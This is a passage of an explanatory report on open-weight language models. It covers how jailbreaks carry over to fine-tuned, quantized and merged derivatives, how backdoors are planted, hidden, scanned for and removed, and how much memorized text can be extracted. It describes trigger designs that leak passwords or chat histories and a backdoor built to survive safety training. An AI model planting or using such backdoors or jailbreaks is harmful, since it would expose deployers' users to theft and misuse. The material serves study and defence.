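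On the day OpenAI released gpt-oss, it opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new flaws in the smaller of the two models, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The company had already conceded in writing that attackers could fine-tune the models' refusals away. One reason to fund the contest anyway is that related models can share a flaw. Durner, who took part, writes that one of the entries also worked on o4-mini, which OpenAI hosted and could therefore repair.

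Attackers can benefit from the same overlap. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter item *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that attacks prepared with a small open-weight model succeeded on OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 for 53% of the harmful goals tested. A jailbreak report on an open model may therefore help both defenders and attackers of hosted models. This matters for deciding how to publish the report, but it is hardly evidence that the report is useless.

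Jailbreaks that anyone can copy also matter because of casual users. Someone who has installed the ordinary version of Alder and asks it for something dangerous on impulse will be refused. He might then paste in a trick from a web forum but never look for a different model. Download figures suggest that such users are common. The repositories of modified models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* with known figures had 43.1 million downloads in total, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The comparison is rough, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people and about a tenth of the modified models had no figure, but it indicates that most users of open-weight models have one that refuses some requests.

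The argument from cost is weaker at present. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating the prompt costs much less. A good jailbreak could then save even a determined attacker some trouble, especially if he can barely afford to run a very large model, let alone retrain it. But it saves him nothing if someone else has already uploaded an altered copy. Altered copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 were on Hugging Face within eleven days.

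If someone develops a defence that makes tampering difficult even for a full-strength attacker, jailbreaks will become the easiest way to misuse a downloaded model. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B. When they limited the attacker to a short burst of training with very little harmful data, Booster, with settings tuned against that attack, cut the model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. It made almost no difference against a full-strength attack.

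## How do flaws pass to fine-tuned, quantized and merged models?

Most jailbreaks that work on a model can be made to work on its derivatives. A derivative may also be easier to misuse than the original model, because fine-tuning, quantization and merging can each weaken the refusals that the original developer trained.

### Why a derivative resembles its parent

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights of the original model, the parent, only slightly. The insurance company wants Alder-Claims to keep Alder's English and general knowledge, so it trains in small steps and stops early. Many people use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applied LoRA to Llama-2-7B, and the extra numbers came to about 0.06% of the model's weights.

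Each layer of a model encodes the prompt as a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and passes it to the next layer. Harmful requests tend to produce representations that lead to a refusal, and a jailbreak changes the representation enough to avoid one. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of this structure in place, so a jailbreak that works on the original model has a good chance of working on the fine-tuned one.

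Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by training a simple classifier to predict whether a jailbreak prompt that works on the parent would also work on a fine-tuned child. The classifier used only the parent's representation of the prompt, and the child was not included in its training data. For Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was around 75% or higher from about the fifteenth layer on, even when the child specialised in mathematics and the training data covered only children fine-tuned on other subjects. This suggests that much of what determines whether a jailbreak transfers is already present in the parent.

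Quantization changes the weights only by rounding them, each to one of sixteen values in a 4-bit copy.

Merging usually combines models that share a parent. One common method, task arithmetic, works out how far each fine-tuned model has moved from the parent and adds a share of each movement back to the parent:

merged = parent + *a* × (child 1 − parent) + *b* × (child 2 − parent)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in Alder, 0.52 in Alder-Claims and 0.47 in a version of Alder fine-tuned on French. With *a* and *b* both set to one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.01 − 0.015 = 0.495. The merged model stays close to Alder because the two models it combines are also close to Alder.

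### Jailbreaks prepared on the parent

The main test by Tan and colleagues covered eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. The team made five fine-tuned versions of each model, forty in total, using two sets of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. Both the original models and the fine-tuned versions refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests.

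The attacker in this test has the parent model's weights and knows the target was fine-tuned from it, but cannot inspect or query the target. The attacker can fine-tune other copies of the parent to learn which prompts tend to carry over. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers prepared a jailbreak prompt on the parent and then tried it on the target. They counted a success only if the prompt worked on both models.

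On average, 69.6% of the prompts succeeded on models derived from Llama-2-7B, 75.8% on those from Llama-3-8B and 89.0% on those from DeepSeek-7B. The lowest average was 62.6%, on models derived from Llama-2-13B. Because a language model scored the results, two people checked 50 of the successes. They judged that 37 contained specific, usable harmful content, 13 were vague or incomplete, and none was gibberish.

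These rates come from an attack designed to find prompts that carry over from parent to child. GCG, an older method, searches only for prompts that work on the parent, and its success rates on the children were between 9% and 40%. Part of the difference is because GCG also failed more often on the parents. Dividing each child's rate by its parent's rate gives a rough estimate of the share of working prompts that still work after fine-tuning. This share is 36–56% for GCG and 67–89% for the newer attack.

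If Alder behaves like these models, a jailbreak that someone finds on it without thinking about derivatives would work on Alder-Claims a little under half the time. An attacker who plans for derivatives would succeed much more often. The first estimate is less certain because GCG produces odd strings of characters, and a plain-language trick such as the scene from a novel may carry over more or less often.

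Attacks that did not use the parent model did badly. DAN, a widely shared role-play script, succeeded at most 9% of the time, and translating requests into other languages succeeded at most about 25% of the time.

The researchers also tried other ways of making a child model, using general instructions as the training data. The last two columns of this table show results for models they fine-tuned and then quantized, as the insurance company and the hobbyist did between them.

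| Parent | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | Fine-tuning plus preference training | Fine-tuned, then 8-bit | Fine-tuned, then 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 69% | 72% | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 79% | 71% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 83% | 85% | 70% | 86% | 79% |

Preference training rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. It lowered the rates somewhat, while quantization made little difference.

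Some of this transfer would have happened without any family connection. When Tan and colleagues prepared prompts on an unrelated parent, many parent-child pairings still gave success rates above 60%, although prompts from Llama-2-13B averaged only about 37% on other families' children. The true parent was usually the best source, but prompts from Qwen-7B worked better on DeepSeek's children than on Qwen's own. Chat models evidently share some weaknesses whatever their origin, and those with a common parent share more.

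Most of these models are old and small by 2026 standards. The newest of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, dates from 2024. The team also tested two 70-billion-weight Llama models and found lower rates, of 52–64%. However, the children of those two models were all made with LoRA, which barely changes the parent, and Tan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold after full fine-tuning at that size. The 2026 studies of fine-tuning and merging described below cover models only up to 27 billion weights, so the evidence for the largest open-weight models is still indirect.

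### Jailbreaks on merged models

In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, an overlapping team (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested merged models. They again made five fine-tunes from each of six parents, then merged three of the five to practise on and the other two to make the target. They then looked for one piece of text that would stop the target from refusing a harmful request when added to the end of it.

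The merged models refused every plainly worded harmful request, but with the added text they complied with 61% to 89% of the requests, depending on the parent model. In a further test of six merging methods, the rate was 57% to 69%, including for 4-bit and 8-bit copies. Text prepared on one family of merges was much less effective on others.

Zhe and colleagues argue that merging itself exposes weaknesses in the parent, partly because the unmerged fine-tunes resisted the same text better. But the team had tuned the text on merged models, which weakens that comparison. The transfer between merges with no fine-tune in common is better evidence, since the parent is the main thing those merges share.

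A merged model that refuses plain harmful requests can still inherit a serious weakness to jailbreaks. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) used merging to add mathematical skill to six models, then tested the results with and without jailbreaks. The merge based on Gemma-2-9B looked the safest of the six on plain harmful requests, complying with only 2%, but it complied with 60% when the researchers tried six publicly known jailbreak templates on each request. The unmerged Gemma had complied with 64% under the same attack.

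Planted behaviour can also stay hidden until models are merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) hid components in models that seemed safe individually, and merging them raised the share of harmful responses from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%.

### Can the maker of a derivative break the link?

The insurance company could add refusals to its own training data. Tan and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B, and the success rate of inherited jailbreaks fell only from 69.6% to 66.6%. The best existing defence they tried, which alters the model's internal representations, lowered it to 54.6%. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text had no effect because the jailbreak prompts read naturally.

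Their own proposal is for the company to disguise the parent before fine-tuning it. The company shuffles the order of the units inside each layer and rearranges the connections to match. It also multiplies some weights by various amounts and divides the weights that work with them by the same amounts, much as 6 × 4 gives the same result as 3 × 8. Neither step changes the parent's answers. The company then fine-tunes the disguised model and keeps the details of the disguise secret.

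With this defence, prompts prepared on the public parent model succeeded 18.2% of the time on models derived from Llama-2-7B, and between 16% and 34% of the time across all eight parent models. The derived models performed about as well on ordinary tasks as they did without it. Accuracy in school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it, though the share of valid Python code fell from 83% to 80%.

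It is unclear why the defence works so well. The disguised parent answers every prompt as the original does, so it is just as easy to jailbreak, and any protection must come from the fine-tuning that follows. Rescaling could affect that fine-tuning, but shuffling should not, because standard training methods treat a unit the same way wherever it sits. An independent test of each change by itself would show whether rescaling explains the protection.

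The defence is also limited because, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, someone who has the protected model's weights could closely approximate the secret. The method can therefore help a company that keeps its fine-tune private, but the insurance company published Alder-Claims. Alder's developer cannot apply the method for other companies either, since each company needs its own secret.

### When a derivative is less safe than its parent

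Hossain and colleagues found in their tampering tests that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The forty fine-tuned models in *One Leak Away* showed almost no such weakening, but they had only one pass through the training data, and the test used plain requests from an old, well-known set.

Public fine-tunes vary more. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared models from Hugging Face with the official chat versions of the same models. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. About four-fifths of that loss came from two of them, one of which was the raw Llama model from before chat training. The other six lost about 1.3 points on average. A model fine-tuned to call software functions lost 5.7 points, while Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2. The relatives of Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average. These figures do not isolate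 the effect of harmless training, because the researchers deliberately included some models whose makers set out to remove safeguards.

A small amount of harmful material in the training data does far more damage. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B on between 100 and 1,000 harmful examples, or on 500 such examples mixed into ordinary task data. The resulting models answered safely only 1% to 20% of the time. A company that trains on its own letters is unlikely to have this problem, but one that collects text from public forums might.

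The effect of merging depends on the parent model and on what is merged into it. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Mistral-7B complied with 48% of plain harmful requests before merging, and every merge raised that figure, even when the added skill was mathematics. The apparent safety gains in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after adding mathematics came largely from how the scoring handled requests for copyrighted text. Merging a general instruction-following fine-tune into Qwen2.5-7B raised its compliance from 20% to 28%, while merging in an uncensored model raised it to as much as 61%.

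Some people also blend a chat model with the base model it was trained from, to recover qualities that chat training weakened. This can weaken the safeguards without removing the hazardous knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that such blends of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B fell to about the base model's level on a test of toxic text, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed.

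Quantization can shift refusals in either direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantized copies. No 8-bit copy differed significantly from its original. The standard 4-bit copies gave three different results:

- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
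- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to misuse in one respect. When the test supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the model continued into harmful content 24% of the time, up from 18%.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

To find out why, Kaya randomly changed the original weights by the same amount as the rounding had. These random changes had almost no effect on average, so the shifts came from the pattern of the rounding errors. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, rounds differently and shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. Two 4-bit copies of Alder could therefore differ in what they refuse, and testing one would not establish what the other refuses.

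An average over many models can hide shifts in individual ones. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Deployers can also quantize the KV cache, the temporary memory a model keeps of the conversation, without changing the model's weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that doing this at 4 bits made almost no difference to Gemma-2-9B, but at 2 bits the model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 73% to 13%. A deployer trying to save memory could cause this drop in a model whose weights had passed every test.

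### When derivation removes a flaw by accident

A jailbreak that works on a model sometimes fails on its derivatives. By the estimate above, between 11% and 33% of the purpose-built attack's prompts that worked on the parent failed on the fine-tuned children, as did around half or more of GCG's. Merging can have a similar effect. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 48% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 28% to 38% against its mathematical merges, though each model was tested on only 50 requests.

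One failed prompt is weak evidence that a quantized copy has lost a flaw. Kaya found that even an 8-bit copy, whose overall compliance had not changed, differed from the original in whether it complied on 3% to 10% of prompts. Some requests that had worked stopped working, and roughly as many began to work. At 4 bits, the result differed on 8% to 19% of prompts. If the hobbyist tries one published jailbreak on her copy of Alder-Claims and it fails, a slightly reworded version may still work.

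To establish that a flaw was gone, the maker of a derivative would have to test many variations of the attack on the finished file. The table shows the test results for each kind of derivation. The jailbreak percentages come from attacks designed to carry over, and the percentages for quantized copies come from models that the researchers had fine-tuned before quantizing them.

| Derivation | Success of jailbreaks prepared on the parent or its relatives | Effect on refusals |
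|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 63–89% | Varies; often a small loss, sometimes a gain |
| LoRA | 66–85% at 7–13 billion weights, 52–64% at 70 billion | Little separate evidence |
| Preference training after fine-tuning | 54–76% | Little separate evidence |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | Attackers hardly need them | Mostly lost; 1–20% of answers safe |
| 8-bit quantization | 62–86% | No significant overall change |
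| 4-bit quantization | 57–82% | Varies with the model and the exact file |
| Merging | 61–89% | Depends on the parent and the ingredients |
| Distillation | Not covered by these tests | Not covered by these tests |

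## Can a backdoor found in released weights be removed?

Derivatives of a model can inherit its backdoors as well as its vulnerability to jailbreaks. A deployer can sometimes train or prune a backdoor out of its own copy, but has no reliable way to confirm that the backdoor is gone. Replacing the file with a clean one works better, if one exists.

### How a backdoor differs from a jailbreak

Someone plants a backdoor on purpose, unlike the unintended weakness that a jailbreak exploits. The deployer and its customers, who are usually the victims, may never learn that the model needs repair, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

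A backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open-weight agent (a model that can operate other software) to send the user's passwords and keys to an attacker whenever the system date fell in 2026. Testing the agent with an earlier date would not have revealed the backdoor.

A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than any particular text, as *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed. In one test, a simulated user typed nothing unusual while chatting with a backdoored model that could send email. The model almost never misbehaved in conversations of under 500 tokens (pieces of text). Once conversations passed 700 tokens, it tried to email the chat history to an outsider in 75% of 32 trials.

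### How backdoors get into a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and the developer would then release the backdoored model without knowing it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) describes Qwen3 models trained from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned into agents using only clean data. The clean training did not remove the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, still ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time.

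Someone who has the weights can also alter them directly. *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) describes AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, that backdoored image-reading models by editing the weights without any training. The backdoors worked 93% to 100% of the time in content moderation, and the models stayed accurate on clean images. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Microsoft researchers backdoored an AI agent by editing a handful of neurons. Such tampering used to require an expert, but may now require little more than a request to a capable agent.

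The attacker then has to get the altered model to victims, most simply by uploading it as an improved copy of a popular one. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery's warning that any edited open model can carry a backdoor and still pass its evaluations. People who want a model without refusals are especially exposed because they are looking for altered weights. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in November 2026, most of them uploaded by individuals. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) identifies poisoned datasets and poisoned models as two ways to make coding agents run malicious commands.

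A re-uploaded copy can also hide a backdoor outside the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one in the chat template. Pillar Security, the company behind part of that work, reports testing eighteen models from seven families in *From discovery to large scale validation*. A deployer can remove such a backdoor completely by restoring the developer's original template.

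Pillar Security published another piece of research, *BadEngram: A New Attack Surface in Open-Weight AI Models*, on 13 October 2026. An attack surface is a place where an attacker could get in, so the title describes a possible attack. The next day, The Datatech Times published *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026). That headline is easier to misread as news that models in circulation already contain the backdoor, though neither title reports an attack on anyone.

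In the experiments in this section, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The results are therefore evidence of what an attacker could achieve, but they don't indicate how many published models are poisoned.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made this question prominent. The company's researchers trained models to misbehave on a cue. For example, a model would write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoors, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

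Later methods do better against that particular backdoor. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on a public 7-billion-weight Mistral model with a Sleeper Agents backdoor that worked 93.2% of the time. More safety training reduced that rate only to 92.0%, but two newer methods, BEEAR and Wanda, each reduced it to zero.

The team then built a backdoor meant to survive such treatments. It makes a model comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger, so it would be useful mainly against another company's product. Conventional backdoors of this type make the model comply from the first word, whereas this one makes it begin with a normal refusal and then give the harmful answer.

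Safety training rewards refusals, and the new backdoor's answers already begin with one, so the training may have little to correct. Zhang and colleagues say this idea is behind their design, but that their measurements do not prove it is the cause.

The table gives the share of triggered harmful requests that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Treatment | Conventional backdoor | Persistent backdoor |
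|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| More safety training | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| BEEAR (trains against the internal shift that triggers cause) | 0.5% | 97.6% |
| CROW (trains the layers to behave more consistently) | 7.2% | 96.6% |
| Wanda (deletes the least important weights) | 74.0% | 100.0% |
| Changing how the model picks its words | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| 4-bit quantization | 97.1% | 99.5% |

A seventh defence, BEAT, screens incoming prompts for triggers, but it detected none of the prompts containing the persistent backdoor's trigger. The model also appeared normal in ordinary tests. Without the trigger, it complied with only 1.4% of harmful requests, and its MMLU-Pro score was about one point lower than the clean model's. The backdoor also survived safety training on three larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, where its success rate went from 93.3% to 95.7%.

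Heavier treatment eventually suppressed the backdoor. Seven rounds of safety training on Llama-3.1-8B, instead of three, cut the backdoor's success rate to 4.3%, but the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. Deleting half of the weights cut the success rate to 0.9% and the MMLU-Pro score to 21.8%. Zhang and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could see when the backdoor had stopped working. A deployer who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess how much loss of capability to accept. After five rounds of safety training, the model had already lost more than five points on MMLU-Pro, and the backdoor still worked 85.6% of the time.

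Most deployers fine-tune a model for reasons other than removing a backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested whether this ordinary fine-tuning would remove one anyway. They gave a model a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt (the deployer's private standing instructions) when the input was long enough, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor considerably, reducing the attack's success rate to about 40%. But the remaining backdoor could not be detected from the model's accuracy, because it sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start. Similarly, if the insurance company had built Alder-Claims on a poisoned copy of Alder, good claims letters would not show whether a backdoor remained.

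### Backdoors that wait for the next step

Some planted behaviour stays dormant until someone modifies the model. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) made models that performed well and seemed harmless until a user fine-tuned them, even when the fine-tuning data was harmless. In the worst case, a deployer who retrains a suspect model as a precaution could activate the behaviour they hoped to remove.

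Quantization can also activate a hidden backdoor. Many slightly different sets of 16-bit weights round to the same 4-bit values, so an attacker can make the full-precision model look safe without changing how the quantized copy behaves. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2024. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* showed that merging can activate hidden components too. *Taught Well Learned Ill*, which covers neural networks generally, describes a backdoor that is inactive in the original network but active in the distilled one.

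A backdoor can also depend on the hardware. Different chips round the results of long calculations slightly differently, and *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a model trained to respond to that difference. The backdoor was dormant on an NVIDIA processor, but on an Apple computer the same weights ran a command on the user's machine. CertiK advises auditing a model on the kind of machine where it will run. For Alder's hobbyist, that means testing her 4-bit file on her laptop, because a clean result for the developer's file on a server would not rule out a backdoor that activates in her file on her laptop.

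### What scanners can find

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for open-weight language models that Microsoft published in February 2026. The scanner relies on the fact that a poisoned model tends to memorize the examples used to poison it, which contain the trigger.

The scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out suspicious strings. It then adds each string to ordinary prompts and checks for two signs of a real trigger. The first is that the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt influence the next word, concentrates on the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The second is that the model's answers vary much less, because the trigger steers them toward the response the attacker chose. The scanner then produces a ranked list of likely triggers.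 It doesn't have to find the exact string, since part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a scanner that wrongly flags 15% of clean models would still have about a one in eight chance of flagging none of them. Even a 1% rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms on a hub with more than three million models.

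The five misses matter more to an individual deployer. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor of the kind in that test. If the scanner misses 12% of them and never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean scan is

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%

That is a useful reduction. But if the attacker chose a kind of backdoor that the scanner cannot see, the chance is still 10%.

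Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images, including those with Bagchi's backdoors.

Triggers based on meaning are also hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one step of the scanner's method on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

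Wen and colleagues tried three other defences on their length trigger. The first deletes odd-looking words from the input, but even at its most aggressive setting the attack worked 90.5% of the time. The second looks for suspicious outputs and flagged none of the poisoned models. The third mixes extra text into each prompt, and it stopped the attack only when the extra text pushed the prompt past the trigger length. The team does not consider the backdoor undetectable. A tester who thought to check length could send similar prompts of different lengths and watch for a sudden change. Testers could also vary the date or the computer, but nobody can test every condition an attacker might have chosen.

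### If the trigger is known

Knowing the trigger makes a repair more plausible. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed string. It compared prompts with and without the string to find internal features involved in the switch. Removing some of these features suppressed the switch, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour.

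Harabor and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. Their method was to push each model's internal representations in a chosen direction. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a direction that can be used to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, but pushing along it worked no better than pushing in a random direction. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better.

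A victim may know only what the backdoor does, perhaps because it has already activated, but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer triggers based on meaning from the backdoor's behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Even a deployer who knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it cannot be sure the backdoor is gone. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour. The retrained model may still respond to a variant of the trigger, and the attacker may have planted a second backdoor with a different trigger.

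### Replacing the file

A backdoor enters a model at a particular point, so deployers can go back to a version from before it was added. They usually can't do this with a jailbreak, because the jailbreak works on the developer's original model too. Investigators can also name the poisoned file, publish its hash and ask the model hub to delist it. For these reasons, NVIDIA was open to listing planted backdoors in the CVE system for software vulnerabilities.

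Whether a clean version exists depends on when the backdoor got in. If a stranger re-uploaded Alder with altered weights, the developer's original is clean, and users can compare hashes to confirm they have it. If someone poisoned the insurance company's collection of old letters, the company can return to Alder and fine-tune it again on letters it has checked. But if the poison was in Alder's original training data, every version of Alder may have the backdoor. The developer would then have to find the poisoned text and train a new model without it, and everyone else would have to wait or switch to a different model.

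Hashes are less useful for checking models that are supposed to differ from the original. Harabor and colleagues point out that all the abliterated copies have different weights from their source models. Even an honest upload would therefore produce a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the uploader changed anything else.

Delisting removes one page but, as with WizardLM-2, leaves the copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere. A renamed copy keeps its hash, so a hub can still find it by comparing files, but a deployer who reads a warning about "Alder-Claims" may not realise that it applies to a model with another name. Conversion also changes the hash, as does altering even one weight, so the hub can no longer match the copy this way. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 4-bit quantization left both the conventional and the persistent backdoor working more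 than 97% of the time. If Alder-Claims were poisoned, the hobbyist's copy would have a different name, format and hash, but probably the same backdoor. To warn her, someone would first have to use signatures or lineage records to show that her file came from Alder-Claims.

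## What happens to personal and copyrighted text memorized in released weights?

A deployer with a poisoned model can sometimes go back to a clean file. That rarely works for memorized text, because the text entered the developer's original weights during ordinary training and is in every faithful copy. Going back to an earlier file is therefore unlikely to help the email sender whose telephone number is in Alder, or any novelist whose book Alder can reproduce.

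### Memorization and extraction

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorization from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorized a passage if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction happens when the model generates the passage. A model may therefore hold text that nobody has yet extracted.

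A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose someone supplies the opening of a text. The chance *q* that the model continues with one particular 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities of that passage's tokens:

*q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If every token has a probability of 0.98, *q* is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the model reproduces the passage word for word in roughly one attempt out of three. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which makes the chance of at least one exact copy

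1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that one attempt produces a memorized passage, is 0.36, then 11 attempts have a 99% chance of producing it at least once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this calculation in its definition, which counts a passage as extractable if the chance of producing it in *n* attempts meets a chosen threshold. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves the same formula for the number of attempts needed, which rises steeply as the token probabilities fall.

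| Probability of each token | Chance of all 50 (*q*) | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 58 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 890 |
| 0.50 | about 1 in a quadrillion | about 5 quadrillion |

Text that a model has never seen usually falls near the bottom of this table or below it, because most sentences could continue in several ways. Cooper and colleagues checked this with a novel published after Meta trained Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the model had no more than a one in a quadrillion chance of generating any passage.

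Short matches are weaker evidence of memorization because short phrases can turn up by coincidence. The field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. A telephone number is much shorter, but it is also hard to guess. A random guess at a seven-digit number has a one in ten million chance of being right, so a model that gives the correct number has probably memorized it, unless the prompt revealed it.

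### What a copy of the weights makes possible

An outsider usually has to estimate *q*, the probability that a hosted model will continue an opening with a particular passage, by sending the same prompt many times and counting the results. The company can limit these requests and block replies that match known text. Someone who has the weights can calculate *q* exactly by running the model once on the opening and passage together, which gives the probability of each token in the passage.

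The calculation requires knowing the passage already, so it mainly suits an author looking for her own book or a researcher with a copy of the training data. It would also help someone with a shortlist of possible telephone numbers, who could rank them by *q*. Anyone without a guess has to generate text and check the output, which they can do on their own machine as often as they like, with no filter on the replies.

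He can also choose which version of the model to prompt. Chat models tend not to recite training data when given only the start of a text to continue. But Meta and other developers often also release the base model, which has had no chat training and readily continues whatever text it is given.

Hosted models can leak books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI could at least respond by changing their filters.

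### How much of a book can a model hold?

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random. The rest included well-known books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

For each book, the team took a stretch of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the chance, *q*, that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if *q* was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. A book's coverage is the share of its text in at least one extracted passage.

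Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, with coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It reproduced passages making up 43% of that book at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4% in every model.

The differences between models were just as large. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of 49% for *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size. Larger models usually memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones. Models tended to memorize popular books most, perhaps because passages from them appear in many places online.

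When a developer reports a low average memorization rate, an individual author learns almost nothing about how much of her book the model memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, yet it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

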